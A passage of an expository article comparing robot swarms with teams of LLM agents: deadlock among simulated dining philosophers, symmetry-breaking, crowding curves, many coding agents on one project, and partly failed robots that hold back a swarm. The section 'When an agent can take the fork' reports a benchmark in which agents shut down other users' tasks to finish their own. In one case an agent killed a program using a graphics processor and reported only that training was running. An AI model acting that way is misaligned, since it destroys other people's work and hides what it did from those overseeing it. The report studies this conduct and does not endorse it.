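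The result for GPT-5.4 is surprising because GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when it took turns in the earlier test. But the prompt had also changed. It now asked each agent to eat as many meals as possible and no longer mentioned the group's total or fairness, so the newer model isn't necessarily worse. Still, the result is evidence against the advice that taking turns is enough to prevent deadlock.

A low deadlock rate can also mislead. Mistral-Small 24B agents deadlocked in only 17 percent of episodes but never ate. Each episode lasted only five rounds and a meal takes three turns, so the agents could eat at most five meals between them. Claude Opus 4.7 agents averaged 2.6.

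Language models do much better when they write the rules for sharing resources than when they take part themselves. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to design a protocol for seven dining philosophers, then had a program check every possible sequence of moves. The model's first attempt, which set an order for picking up forks, passed, as did its first attempts at the eight other tasks that involved only locks.

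Xia and colleagues then had a weaker model, gpt-5-mini, carry out 48 tasks, most of them more complicated than the dining table. Teams that could only chat ended in deadlock or livelock in 33 percent of runs, and 61 percent of their tool calls ran into something another agent was using. With the checked protocol in each agent's prompt, the rate of deadlock or livelock was 21 percent. It fell to 9 percent when software also rejected any message or lock request outside the protocol, and to 4.5 percent when a mediator handled every lock and message. But the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed, and its teams met all their objectives in only 45 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for teams with only the rejection software. A rule in the prompt completely solved the problem for Gemini at the dining table, but these runs suggest it would only partly solve it in longer tasks. Locks alone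 don't solve it either. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents holding ordinary locks for minutes at a time deadlocked 0.81 times per trial.

### Agents that have to choose differently

Other experiments test the underlying difficulty without forks. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two agents ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. An agent collected a target only if the other didn't pick it in the same step. If both agents draw from the same probability distribution over eight targets, they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. A perfect run takes four steps, and its probability is at most

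7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

This limit holds for any model, prompt or sampling temperature, as long as nothing distinguishes the agents. Yuan and colleagues gave their agents a reasoning scheme for dividing up the targets. Without labels, the agents finished in time in 0.7 percent of episodes at temperature 0, where sampling is close to deterministic, and in 13 percent at temperature 0.7. Numbering the agents raised these rates to 93 and 99 percent. At temperature 0, agents labelled "Leader" and "Follower" but without the scheme never finished, because neither label determines which agent should take which target. Differences between the corridor robots likewise didn't help when the robots' rule didn't use them.

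Yuan and colleagues also varied how similar the agents' inputs were. Two agents with no special scheme succeeded 41 percent of the time when they saw the targets listed in the same order, and 95 percent of the time when one saw the list reversed. In a version where both had to pick the same target, reversing one list cut success from 97 percent to zero. Using two different models had a much smaller effect: pairs of Qwen agents succeeded 41 percent of the time, pairs of Gemma agents 49 percent and mixed pairs 53 percent. Agents from different companies can therefore still share the tendencies that make them collide.

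LLM agents often block each other over shared resources. Across about 53,000 games, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model do well when they must match but tend to make the same choice when they must differ. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that a shared forecast pushed agents onto the same road in a two-road traffic game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that agents competing for limited capacity coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines.

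More capable models sometimes resolve these conflicts unaided. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed agents on rings of 3, 5 or 11 and asked each to pick one of two colours that its neighbours weren't using. If all start with the same colour and all switch, they flip back and forth forever. Out of a best achievable score of 100, GPT-4.1 Nano scored between 1 and 4, even though its answers were sampled at temperature 1.0. OpenAI's o3 scored between 58 and 73 after its agents learned to wait a turn before switching. In a smaller trial on rings of three only, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest ID number should switch and the others stay. Each setting was run at most five times, and a simple rule by which each agent updates with probability 0.3 scored higher than o3 on all three ring sizes.

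A plausible coordination rule can still leave agents stuck. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players have to pick the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers numbered differently. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that if each player copies the other, they will keep swapping, so exactly one should move. It proposed that both start on lever 1, and that a player who sees the other on a higher number should follow while the other stays. But unless both players' lever 1 is the same lever, each sees the other on a higher number and both move. Each then sees the other on lever 1 and stays. The rule replaces a livelock with a deadlock because it treats the two players alike.

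### When an agent can take the fork

Agents with control of a computer can often seize a resource that another task is using, whereas the philosophers in these experiments cannot take a neighbour's fork. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models on 268 cases in which an agent needs something that another task is already using, such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other task failed. When asked to start a training job, GPT-5.5 shut down the program that was using the graphics processor and reported only that training was running.

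The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 65 percent of runs, and they were more likely to interfere in those runs than in the others. When the prompt asked them not to affect existing work, the rate of successful takeovers fell only to 38 percent. Xie and colleagues designed every case to contain a conflict and let the agents act without approval, so these figures don't measure how often agents interfere in ordinary use. Each conflict was also with a running program or an existing booking, rather than with another agent making decisions. Still, the experiment shows that the standoffs in the dining-table scenario depend partly on a rule that real computers may not enforce.

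### Did the robots predict this?

The cause of the circular jam looks the same as in the corridor. The agents reason the same way from the same view, and they commit before anything distinguishes them. Random sampling does usually prevent strict symmetry between language models, as argued in the last section, but their choices still coincide often enough to jam a small table.

The evidence that similarity makes agents block each other is stronger for LLM agents than for robots. The reversed-list experiment shows directly that LLM agents collide less when their inputs differ. For robots, the case rests mainly on the symmetry argument, since none of the experiments on learned planners varied how alike the robots were. The effects of group size can't be compared, although PRIMAL's robots did worse as their numbers grew and the LLM philosophers did better. Each new philosopher brings another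 fork, whereas more robots have to share the same floor. A PRIMAL trial also failed if one robot was late, while a table deadlocks only if everyone is stuck.

The same remedies help robots and LLM agents. An order of precedence ends the blocking both in the corridor and at the table. Randomness helped both the box-pushing robots and Gemini, though Gemini's prompt also explained the problem. The LLM evidence is limited to 20 episodes per remedy with one superseded model.

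Claude's over-waiting fails the test on cause because it comes from a tendency of the model. A random delay would add more waiting, and it is unclear whether a fixed order would solve the problem. The takeovers have no counterpart among the robots that pushed boxes or met in corridors, because none of those robots could switch off a teammate.

Even where the parallel holds, the robot experiments weren't needed to predict it, because Dijkstra's puzzle and Lehmann and Rabin's proof are both older. Neither computing theory nor robotics would have suggested that LLMs would be better at designing a protocol than at playing the game themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct protocol for seven philosophers at the first attempt, but its successor still deadlocked in one episode out of ten when playing with five.

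## Robot and LLM teams that slow down as they grow

A group can lose much of its output without getting stuck. In a foraging swarm, robots search an area for small objects, such as pucks, and carry them to a collection point called home. Two robots usually finish sooner than one, but robots collect nothing while they steer around each other. Roboticists call the resulting loss of output per robot "interference". In a large enough group, adding a robot can reduce what the others collect by more than the new robot brings in, so total output falls.

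### Why there is a best group size

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a robot with nobody in its way delivers one puck a minute, and each robot in a group of N delivers e^(−aN), where a measures how much the robots hinder each other. The group's total is

N·e^(−aN).

The slope of this curve, (1 − aN)·e^(−aN), is zero at N = 1/a. If a is 0.1, ten robots deliver the most:

| Robots | Pucks per minute, each | Pucks per minute, total |
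|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 3.68 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 3.35 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2.71 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1.49 |

When total output peaks, each robot works at 37 percent of its unhindered rate, whatever the value of a. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so five robots deliver 82 percent as much as ten. If robots are expensive, it is therefore better to buy far fewer than the number that maximizes output.

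The toy example simply assumes that output per robot falls exponentially. In 2002, Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan derived the fall from what the robots do, in a model that Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, set out in full. A robot is searching, carrying a puck home, or avoiding another robot, and the equations track the average number of robots in each state. Carrying a puck home takes 16 seconds if nobody is in the way. In a group of N robots, it takes

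16 × (1 + 0.08·τ·N) seconds,

where τ is the time a robot needs to get around another one. The 0.08 is the rate at which a homing robot meets others. It is twice the rate for searching robots, because robots crowd together near home. With τ at 3 seconds, the trip takes about 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 in a group of ten.

If trip time grew only in proportion to N, total deliveries would level off rather than fall as robots were added. But in the simulations τ also grew with N, because a robot that dodges one neighbour in a crowd soon meets another. Lerman and colleagues therefore let τ rise with N in the model. Trip time then grows roughly with N², and beyond some group size, adding robots reduces total deliveries.

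They compared the model with simulations of one to ten robots and 20 pucks. The time to collect all the pucks fell and then rose as the group grew, and output per robot fell with every robot added. The model matched the simulations well, but the rise in τ came from the same simulations, so the match doesn't independently test that step.

*Towards Swarm Calculus* (Hamann, 2012) fitted a more general curve, in which total output is proportional to N^b·e^(−cN) and peaks at N = b/c. For Lerman and Galstyan's foraging results, b was 1.24 and c was 0.20, so output peaks at about six robots. On the fitted curve, six robots do 3.4 times the work of one, but ten do only 2.9 times as much as one.

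The same formula fits simulated swarms that make collective decisions or move towards a light, so it is a poor guide to causes. Hamann describes N^b as the swarm's potential for cooperation, and a value of b above 1 would normally suggest that robots help each other. Lerman and Galstyan's foragers didn't help each other, and Hamann doubts that the parameters can be interpreted so directly.

An average curve can also hide differences between individual runs. When Hamann simulated groups of robots that had to move towards a light together, groups of 16 to 40 either moved steadily forward or stayed almost in place as their robots made one U-turn after another, so the average speed described neither kind of group. Falling average output can therefore mean that every group slows down a little, or that more groups fail completely.

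*Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that physical crowding causes the fall. Simulated robots sampled a floor of black and white tiles and voted on which colour was more common. Without physical interference, accuracy rose with group size and then levelled off, as expected when more independent voters take part. When the robots restricted each other's movement, accuracy rose and then fell.

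### Which remedies move the peak

In a 2001 paper that Hamann quotes, Esben Østergaard, Gaurav Sukhatme and Maja Matarić wrote that a different way of doing the task can move the peak but can't change the general shape of the curve. Later work mostly supports this, as long as the robots share one fixed area.

Changing the location of home can shift the peak. Ken Sugawara and colleagues put home in the middle of the arena instead of at the edge, and the time their robots needed fell in proportion to 1/N, with no downturn in performance. Lerman and colleagues attribute the difference to less crowding around a central home. The two studies used different systems, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and a large enough swarm would presumably crowd a central home too.

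Interference depends on density rather than on the number of robots, so a larger floor should remove the peak if there are also more objects to collect and home doesn't become a bottleneck. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) reports that a later model of interference closely matched foraging experiments with large swarms at constant density, but was less accurate for the most difficult layout of objects.

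Dividing the existing floor into zones, unlike adding floor, doesn't in itself reduce crowding. In the toy example, half the robots in half the space are just as crowded as before, so the robots in two zones together deliver exactly as much as they did on the undivided floor. Zones help if they keep robots away from a shared bottleneck. Task partitioning does this by splitting each delivery into stages. In a bucket brigade, each robot carries a puck a short way and leaves it for the next, so only a few robots need to go near home.

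When there are several tasks, designers can also divide the robots among them. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues assign robots by marginal gain, so each additional robot goes where it improves performance most. In their example, 24 robots split into teams of 11, 9, 3 and 1, with more robots on the easier tasks, but in large swarms the harder tasks get more. Each task's performance curve still peaks at some team size, but the method avoids crowding one task while another can still use more robots. It requires a central computer that knows every task's curve in advance, and the robots can't switch tasks later.

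Adapting the team size doesn't move the peak either, but it can prevent the fall in output beyond it. In the toy example, a swarm of 20 raises its output from 2.71 to 3.68 pucks a minute by parking ten robots. The robots need a local sign that there are too many of them, such as the time they lose to collisions, and somewhere to park out of the way.

Robots hinder each other less when they behave in different ways. In *Heterogeneous Foraging Swarms Can Be Better* (2025), Gal Kaminka and Yinon Douchan let each robot learn how to respond when it was about to collide. Robots that learned only to reduce their own lost time could make the whole swarm do worse. A reward based on each robot's estimated effect on the swarm worked better, both in simulation and on real robots, and it led robots to adopt different responses. Shtossel and Kaminka's corrected reward, described earlier, follows the same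 idea. In the toy example, lowering a from 0.1 to 0.075 would move the peak from 10 robots to about 13 and raise the maximum output by a third, but a large enough swarm would still slow down.

Mixing search strategies may also help. *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which robots that chose among several evolved strategies outperformed uniform swarms. It also warns that controllers optimized for one team size tend to do worse at others. Part of a measured decline may therefore come from using a controller at a team size it wasn't tuned for, rather than from crowding.

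### Queueing and keeping up to date

Computer engineers had studied similar curves before swarm researchers did. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, compare the two fields using the Universal Scalability Law, which Neil Gunther proposed in 1993. It gives the speed of N processors relative to one as

S(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

The first parameter, σ, measures contention, which is time lost queueing for something only one processor can use at a time. The second, κ, measures the time spent keeping processors consistent with each other, which grows with the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2. With contention alone, speed levels off at 1/σ. If κ is above zero, speed peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls.

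*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives examples of each. Contention slows tasks that need locks, while computers that hold different versions of an application's data are slowed by the work of keeping it consistent. Teams of coding agents can have both problems, since they may queue for a lock on a shared file and may have to find out what the others have changed.

### Many coding agents on one project

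Early in 2026, two companies described projects in which many LLM agents worked on the same software. Both accounts are the developers' own, and neither includes a controlled comparison of team sizes.

The first is *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January by Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. At first, Cursor gave all agents equal status and let them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same one. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

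If contention caused the whole loss, these figures would imply a σ of about 0.30 to 0.47. Speed would then level off at 2.1 to 3.4 times that of one agent, so a team of a hundred would hardly have been faster than the twenty. This is only a rough calculation from Lin's informal estimate, but it suggests why Cursor changed the design instead of adding agents.

Its next version had no locks. Agents could read the shared file freely, but the system rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made only small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult tasks.

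Reorganizing the agents into a hierarchy helped. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents completed them without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Cursor also removed an "integrator" that was supposed to check quality and resolve conflicts, because it had become another bottleneck. Lin reports that the system ran hundreds of workers at once with few conflicts, and that in about a week it wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. The number of lines is weak evidence of how good the browser was or how many of the workers were needed.

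The second account is *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one of about 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. They had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. The agents often had to merge conflicting changes and usually succeeded.

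This worked while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that was effectively one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The locks didn't help because they only stopped agents from claiming the same task, and there was now only one task.

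Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. The same number of agents could then work in parallel again, looking for different bugs in different files.

### More agents on the same budget

The most systematic experiment is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations:

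- In independent teams, agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their answers together without comparing them.
- In decentralized teams, all agents debated with each other.
- In centralized teams, an orchestrator handed out work and checked the results.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

The results depended much more on the task than on having a team:

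| Benchmark | Task | Success of one agent | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
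| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so the 81 percent gain on Finance Agent is a rise in success rate from 35 to 63 percent. The average effect over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent.

Finance tasks divide naturally because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item is a sequence of steps, and a single agent can look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

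The experiment was designed to hold the total reasoning budget fixed at an average of about 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per trial. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team took 44.3, so if the budgets were equal, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team had 110. Much of the loss may therefore come from splitting the budget rather than from agents hindering each other. Each new robot in a foraging swarm adds its own battery and motor, so a comparable swarm experiment would have to divide one battery among all the robots.

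Kim and colleagues also varied team size, though with only two models. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents performed best with seven members and worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralized teams gained little beyond five members. These results are the closest to the foraging curve, but the fixed budget again makes their cause uncertain. Both models are from 2025, and teams of later models may peak at different sizes.

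Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves a team less room to improve. The threshold also fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task on the two benchmarks for software and command-line work. But the statistical support is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Their regression includes a term that tests whether extra agents help less when one agent already does well, and it did not hold up under the strictest checks. The term that did hold up shows only that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The threshold also doesn't explain every case. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored well below 45 percent, yet centralized teams did worse than the single agent.

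The paper reports an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, the extra work caused by coordination failures, so 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many errors. Across all six benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success after Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination. The data support having someone check the agents' work, but the benefit is much smaller than 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

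### What later experiments measured

Two papers from 2026 show how much the answer depends on what researchers hold fixed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that many comparisons give teams more tools, context or messages than single agents, so a team's gain may come from extra information rather than better coordination. They gave five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompt template, limited the length of each reply, and asked for forecasts on 100 prediction-market questions. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they let total computation vary between arrangements. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

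Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications with the model Kimi K2. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents for most applications and then rose. Wu and colleagues call the team size at this minimum the optimal number of agents.

It is not the best team size in the usual sense, because it measures neither the quality of the software nor how quickly the agents finished it. A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a project needs F tokens of planning however many agents there are, each agent uses c tokens, and messages between agents add d·n² tokens for a team of n. Tokens per agent are then

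F/n + c + d·n,

which is lowest at n = √(F/d). The minimum appears just because more agents share the fixed cost, even if the extra agents contribute nothing. Total token use rose throughout the experiment, so if quality did not improve, the cheapest team was the smallest.

### A shared curve and a partly shared cause

The similar shape of these curves is weak evidence of a common cause. Hamann and Reina fitted a single model to a database server, a wireless network, simulated foraging robots that could pass through each other, and simulated foraging robots with solid bodies. In the model, each member is working alone, interacting or blocked. A database has no bodies to collide, so a good fit to both the database and the robots doesn't show what blocked the members of either.

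Contention is the best supported of the possible common causes. Foraging robots all have to return home, and Carlini's agents all had to get past the same kernel bug. In both cases, the slowdown depends on the number of members per separate place to work, and spreading out the work helps. However, the evidence is thin. The robot evidence includes a comparison between two different foraging systems, and the LLM evidence comes from one developer's account, without measurements from before and after the work was spread out.

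Communication overhead is a different problem from crowding. Lerman and Galstyan's robots sent each other no messages, so they lost no time to communication as LLM agents do when they read about each other's work. When Sugawara's robots signaled to each other that they had found a puck, increasing the group's size usually increased its speed more than proportionally. A larger floor would relieve crowded robots, but reducing communication overhead would require giving agents less to read.

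Both kinds of slowdown could have been predicted without robots. In 1967, Gene Amdahl described how work that can't be done in parallel limits speedup, and in 1975 Brooks explained how communication slows large software teams. Brooks also described Harlan Mills's proposed remedy, the "surgical team", in which specialists support one lead programmer instead of all talking to each other. Wu and colleagues built an LLM version with a coordinator and specialist agents. It produced software of similar quality to other agent frameworks' and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

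## A half-broken robot that holds back its swarm

The robots that jammed in corridors and crowded around their home base were all working. Swarm researchers used to assume that broken robots would hardly affect a swarm. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, checked that assumption with a method from safety engineering. They listed six faults a robot could have and worked out how each would affect five things their swarm did as a group, such as staying together or moving towards a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one.

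In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer travel but was still in radio contact with the others. The swarm's rules kept its members within radio range of each other, so the stranded robot could hold the rest in place, an effect called anchoring. A robot that lost all power was the least serious case because the others drove around it. Anchoring results from a partial failure, in which a member cannot do its job but can still influence the others.

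Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms are robust without extra work from their designers. Winfield later tested this idea on real robots with Jan Dyre Bjerknes, and the results were less reassuring.

### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, had ten e-pucks travel as a group to an infrared beacon. No robot could sense the beacon's direction. Each had a sensor that read only "lit" or "unlit", and a robot in another's shadow was unlit. The robots followed three hand-written rules:

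1. A robot that comes too close to another turns away.
2. A robot that hasn't had to turn away for 2.5 seconds heads for the centre of the group, which it estimates from the infrared flashes of its neighbours.
3. A lit robot turns away at a slightly greater distance than an unlit one.

The first two rules keep the group together, and the third moves it towards the beacon. The lit robots at the front keep a little more distance from the robots behind them, so they edge forward, and the others follow because they head for the centre of the group. Ten robots advanced at about 12 centimetres a minute. Groups of two or three didn't move towards the beacon at all, and it took at least five robots to do so reliably.

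A completely dead robot emits no flashes and is only an obstacle, but one whose motors have failed while its electronics still work keeps flashing, so its neighbours include it when they estimate the centre. As the group moves on, the second rule pulls the nearest robots back towards the stranded one. The healthy robots are all following their rules correctly, and bench-testing a single robot would not reveal that its motor failure can stop nine others.

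Bjerknes and Winfield disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. They call this swarm self-repair, although nobody repairs anything. They ran each condition ten times:

| Fault | Mean escape time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
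| One half-broken robot | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two half-broken robots | 1,279 s | not given |

The swarm took 59 seconds longer with one dead robot, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. With a half-broken robot, it took 492 seconds longer than with a dead one, about 3.6 times the standard error of that difference.

With two half-broken robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. The escape time of 1,279 seconds understates the harm because it excludes runs in which the swarm never escaped. Even in the six successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

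### Why extra robots don't help

A bigger swarm has more spares, but also more robots that could half-break and hold back the rest. Winfield and Nembrini had already compared the two effects with a rough formula in which a single half-broken robot stops the swarm, while dead robots stop it only if every robot dies. They assumed that each robot had a 1 in 10 chance of dying and a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming half-broken. The most reliable swarm then had between three and four robots, fewer than most swarm behaviours need.

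Bjerknes and Winfield built a more realistic model. In a k-out-of-N system, at least k of the N parts must work for the whole to work. If each robot survives a period with probability p, independently of the others, the swarm's reliability R is

R = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. For p they used e^(−t/T), where t is the length of the period and T is the average time between failures of one robot. They set T to eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots of other makes.

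Their first version set k to five, the smallest number of robots that can move towards the beacon. On that assumption, a swarm of ten stays reliable for about 100 minutes, and adding robots always helps. But this version treats a failed robot as merely absent. The second version accounts for anchoring by changing k and t.

Since the swarm always escaped from one half-broken robot in ten but often not from two, they set k to 0.9N. The period t is the time the swarm needs to escape, because further failures during an escape can trap it for good. The swarm's width grows in proportion to √N, and its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N. To leave behind a robot that fails somewhere in the group, it has to travel half its width on average. If D and C are constants, this takes

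t = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C / √N) = (D / 2C) · N.

Escape time is therefore proportional to the number of robots. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so t is 87.9·N seconds.

For ten robots, p is e^(−879/28,800), or 0.970, and at least nine must survive:

R = p¹⁰ + 10 · p⁹ · (1 − p) = 0.737 + 0.228 ≈ 0.97.

For 40 robots, the escape takes 3,516 seconds, p falls to 0.885, at least 36 robots must survive, and R is about 0.51. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

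| Robots | Escape time | Failures the swarm can stand | Expected failures | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 44 min | 3 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |

The number of failures a swarm can tolerate grows in proportion to its size, N. The expected number of failures grows roughly with N², because there are more robots and each has more time to fail. The two numbers are equal at about 33 robots. With more reliable robots, the swarm can be larger before it reaches this point. If each robot ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, a swarm of 70 would be about as reliable as the swarm of 20 in the table.

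These estimates extrapolate from trials with ten robots. If 40 robots could escape as quickly as ten, the same formula would give a reliability of 0.99, so the decline depends entirely on the growth in escape time, which Bjerknes and Winfield derived rather than measured. They also acknowledge that the 90 percent threshold may not hold for larger swarms. The model treats every breakdown as the worst kind, although some robots will fail completely and do less harm. The figure of 40 robots is therefore much less certain than the finding that a half-broken robot does more harm than one that has failed completely.

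Later simulations support the direction of the effect. In *Pausing Makes Perfect*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka simulated swarms of 25 to 55 robots that moved together by keeping a preferred distance from their neighbours. A swarm of 25 could slowly escape even when a fifth of its members had stopped, but a single stopped robot disrupted a swarm of 55. However, all the swarms started in the same small area, so the larger ones were denser, which may explain part of the difference.

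### Telling a stopped robot from a moving one

A swarm could ignore its broken members if it could identify them. In 2009, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo proposed a method inspired by fireflies. Each robot flashes a light while it is working, and its neighbours treat it as failed when the flashing stops. This catches robots that have failed completely, which do little harm, but a robot with failed motors may keep flashing.

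Watching for movement is also harder than it sounds. A robot sees only how fast a neighbour moves relative to itself:

relative velocity = neighbour's velocity − own velocity.

Cheap robots measure their own velocity poorly, so they can't reliably work out their neighbours' velocities. Shefi and colleagues based a solution on locusts, which pause between bursts of marching. When a robot stands still, its own velocity is zero, so any neighbour that appears to move is moving. Each of their simulated robots paused for a fraction of a second, noted which neighbours were moving, and treated the rest as obstacles when it set off again.

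The weakness is that a healthy neighbour may be pausing too. When all pauses had the same length, robots misjudged each other so often that a swarm without any faults was less orderly than one that never paused. To find the cause, Shefi and colleagues had robots pause without ignoring anyone. Those robots did as well as robots that never paused, so the misjudgements, not the pauses, had made the swarm less orderly.

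A better rule ended each pause as soon as 70 percent of the neighbours in view were moving. With this rule, swarms of every size tested could escape even when a fifth of their robots had stopped. But they sometimes split into groups that headed in different directions, because ignoring the broken robots can cut the connection between healthy ones. In preliminary tests, a longer sensing range reduced the splitting, as long as robots couldn't see through each other.

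### Containment, shutdown and early maintenance

*An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, 2016) showed that partial failure is an ordinary stage of a robot's battery running down. When the researchers let four e-pucks run down, the wheels stopped first and the lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes, about twice as long as ten robots need, on average, to escape from one half-broken member.

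Timmis and colleagues then simulated ten robots with the beacon rules and drained the batteries of up to five. The unmodified swarm got past two stranded robots but not three. The researchers tried having the nearest healthy robot recharge each stranded one, but this drained the donor. Using three donors per stranded robot took less energy from each, but the donors got in each other's way. Neither rule reliably got the swarm to the beacon once three or more robots had failed.

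The method that worked imitates a granuloma, a cluster of immune cells that walls off an infection. A stranded robot broadcasts how much energy it needs, and only as many neighbours as necessary come to supply it. The robots in this cluster show a green light so that all others treat them as obstacles and move on. With this rule, the swarm reached the beacon even when half its robots had failed.

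The rule keeps the broken robot from holding back most of the swarm while a few others deal with the fault. But it requires robots that can recharge each other, which the simulation assumed. It also relies on the broken robot to report its own fault, and one with a full battery and a jammed wheel would never call for help.

A simpler remedy is to switch the faulty robot off, but it can then become an obstacle. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated groups of 5, 10 or 20 foraging robots whose motors and sensors gradually wore out. Whenever the system switched off a faulty robot, a replacement set out from the base, and the dead robots accumulated. In an arena with three two-metre-wide corridors, they soon blocked the way and sometimes stopped all foraging.

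Dead robots obstructed the others even in the open arena, because they formed clusters. A robot that has to steer around a dead one spends longer beside it, so it is more likely to break down there too and enlarge the obstacle. Replacing dead robots added to the problem, because the dead can then far outnumber the original swarm. Obstruction was milder in the tests without replacements.

In the open arena, a robot with worn-out motors hardly affected O'Keeffe's other foragers, which didn't navigate by each other's positions. In another version of the experiment, robots could find their position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base, so a robot with a weakening sensor could strand every robot further along the chain. A half-broken member therefore does serious harm when others depend on it or when it stands in a bottleneck.

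O'Keeffe's alternative is to send robots back for maintenance while they can still drive. With an automatic fault detector, swarms that did this collected at least 64 percent more than swarms that switched robots off, in every condition but one. The exception was a group of five robots that depended on the chain, and five were too few to maintain it anyway.

Much of this advantage came from the detector, which flagged faults early. For motor faults, its timing suited robots that had to drive home but was too early for shutting them down. When O'Keeffe gave the shutdown method ideal timing, early maintenance did between 16 percent worse and 50 percent better, apart from the same exception. The main benefit of early maintenance may therefore be that it saves the robots. However, it needs a base that robots can reach, and the simulation assumed that repairs there took no time.

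### Robots that send false data

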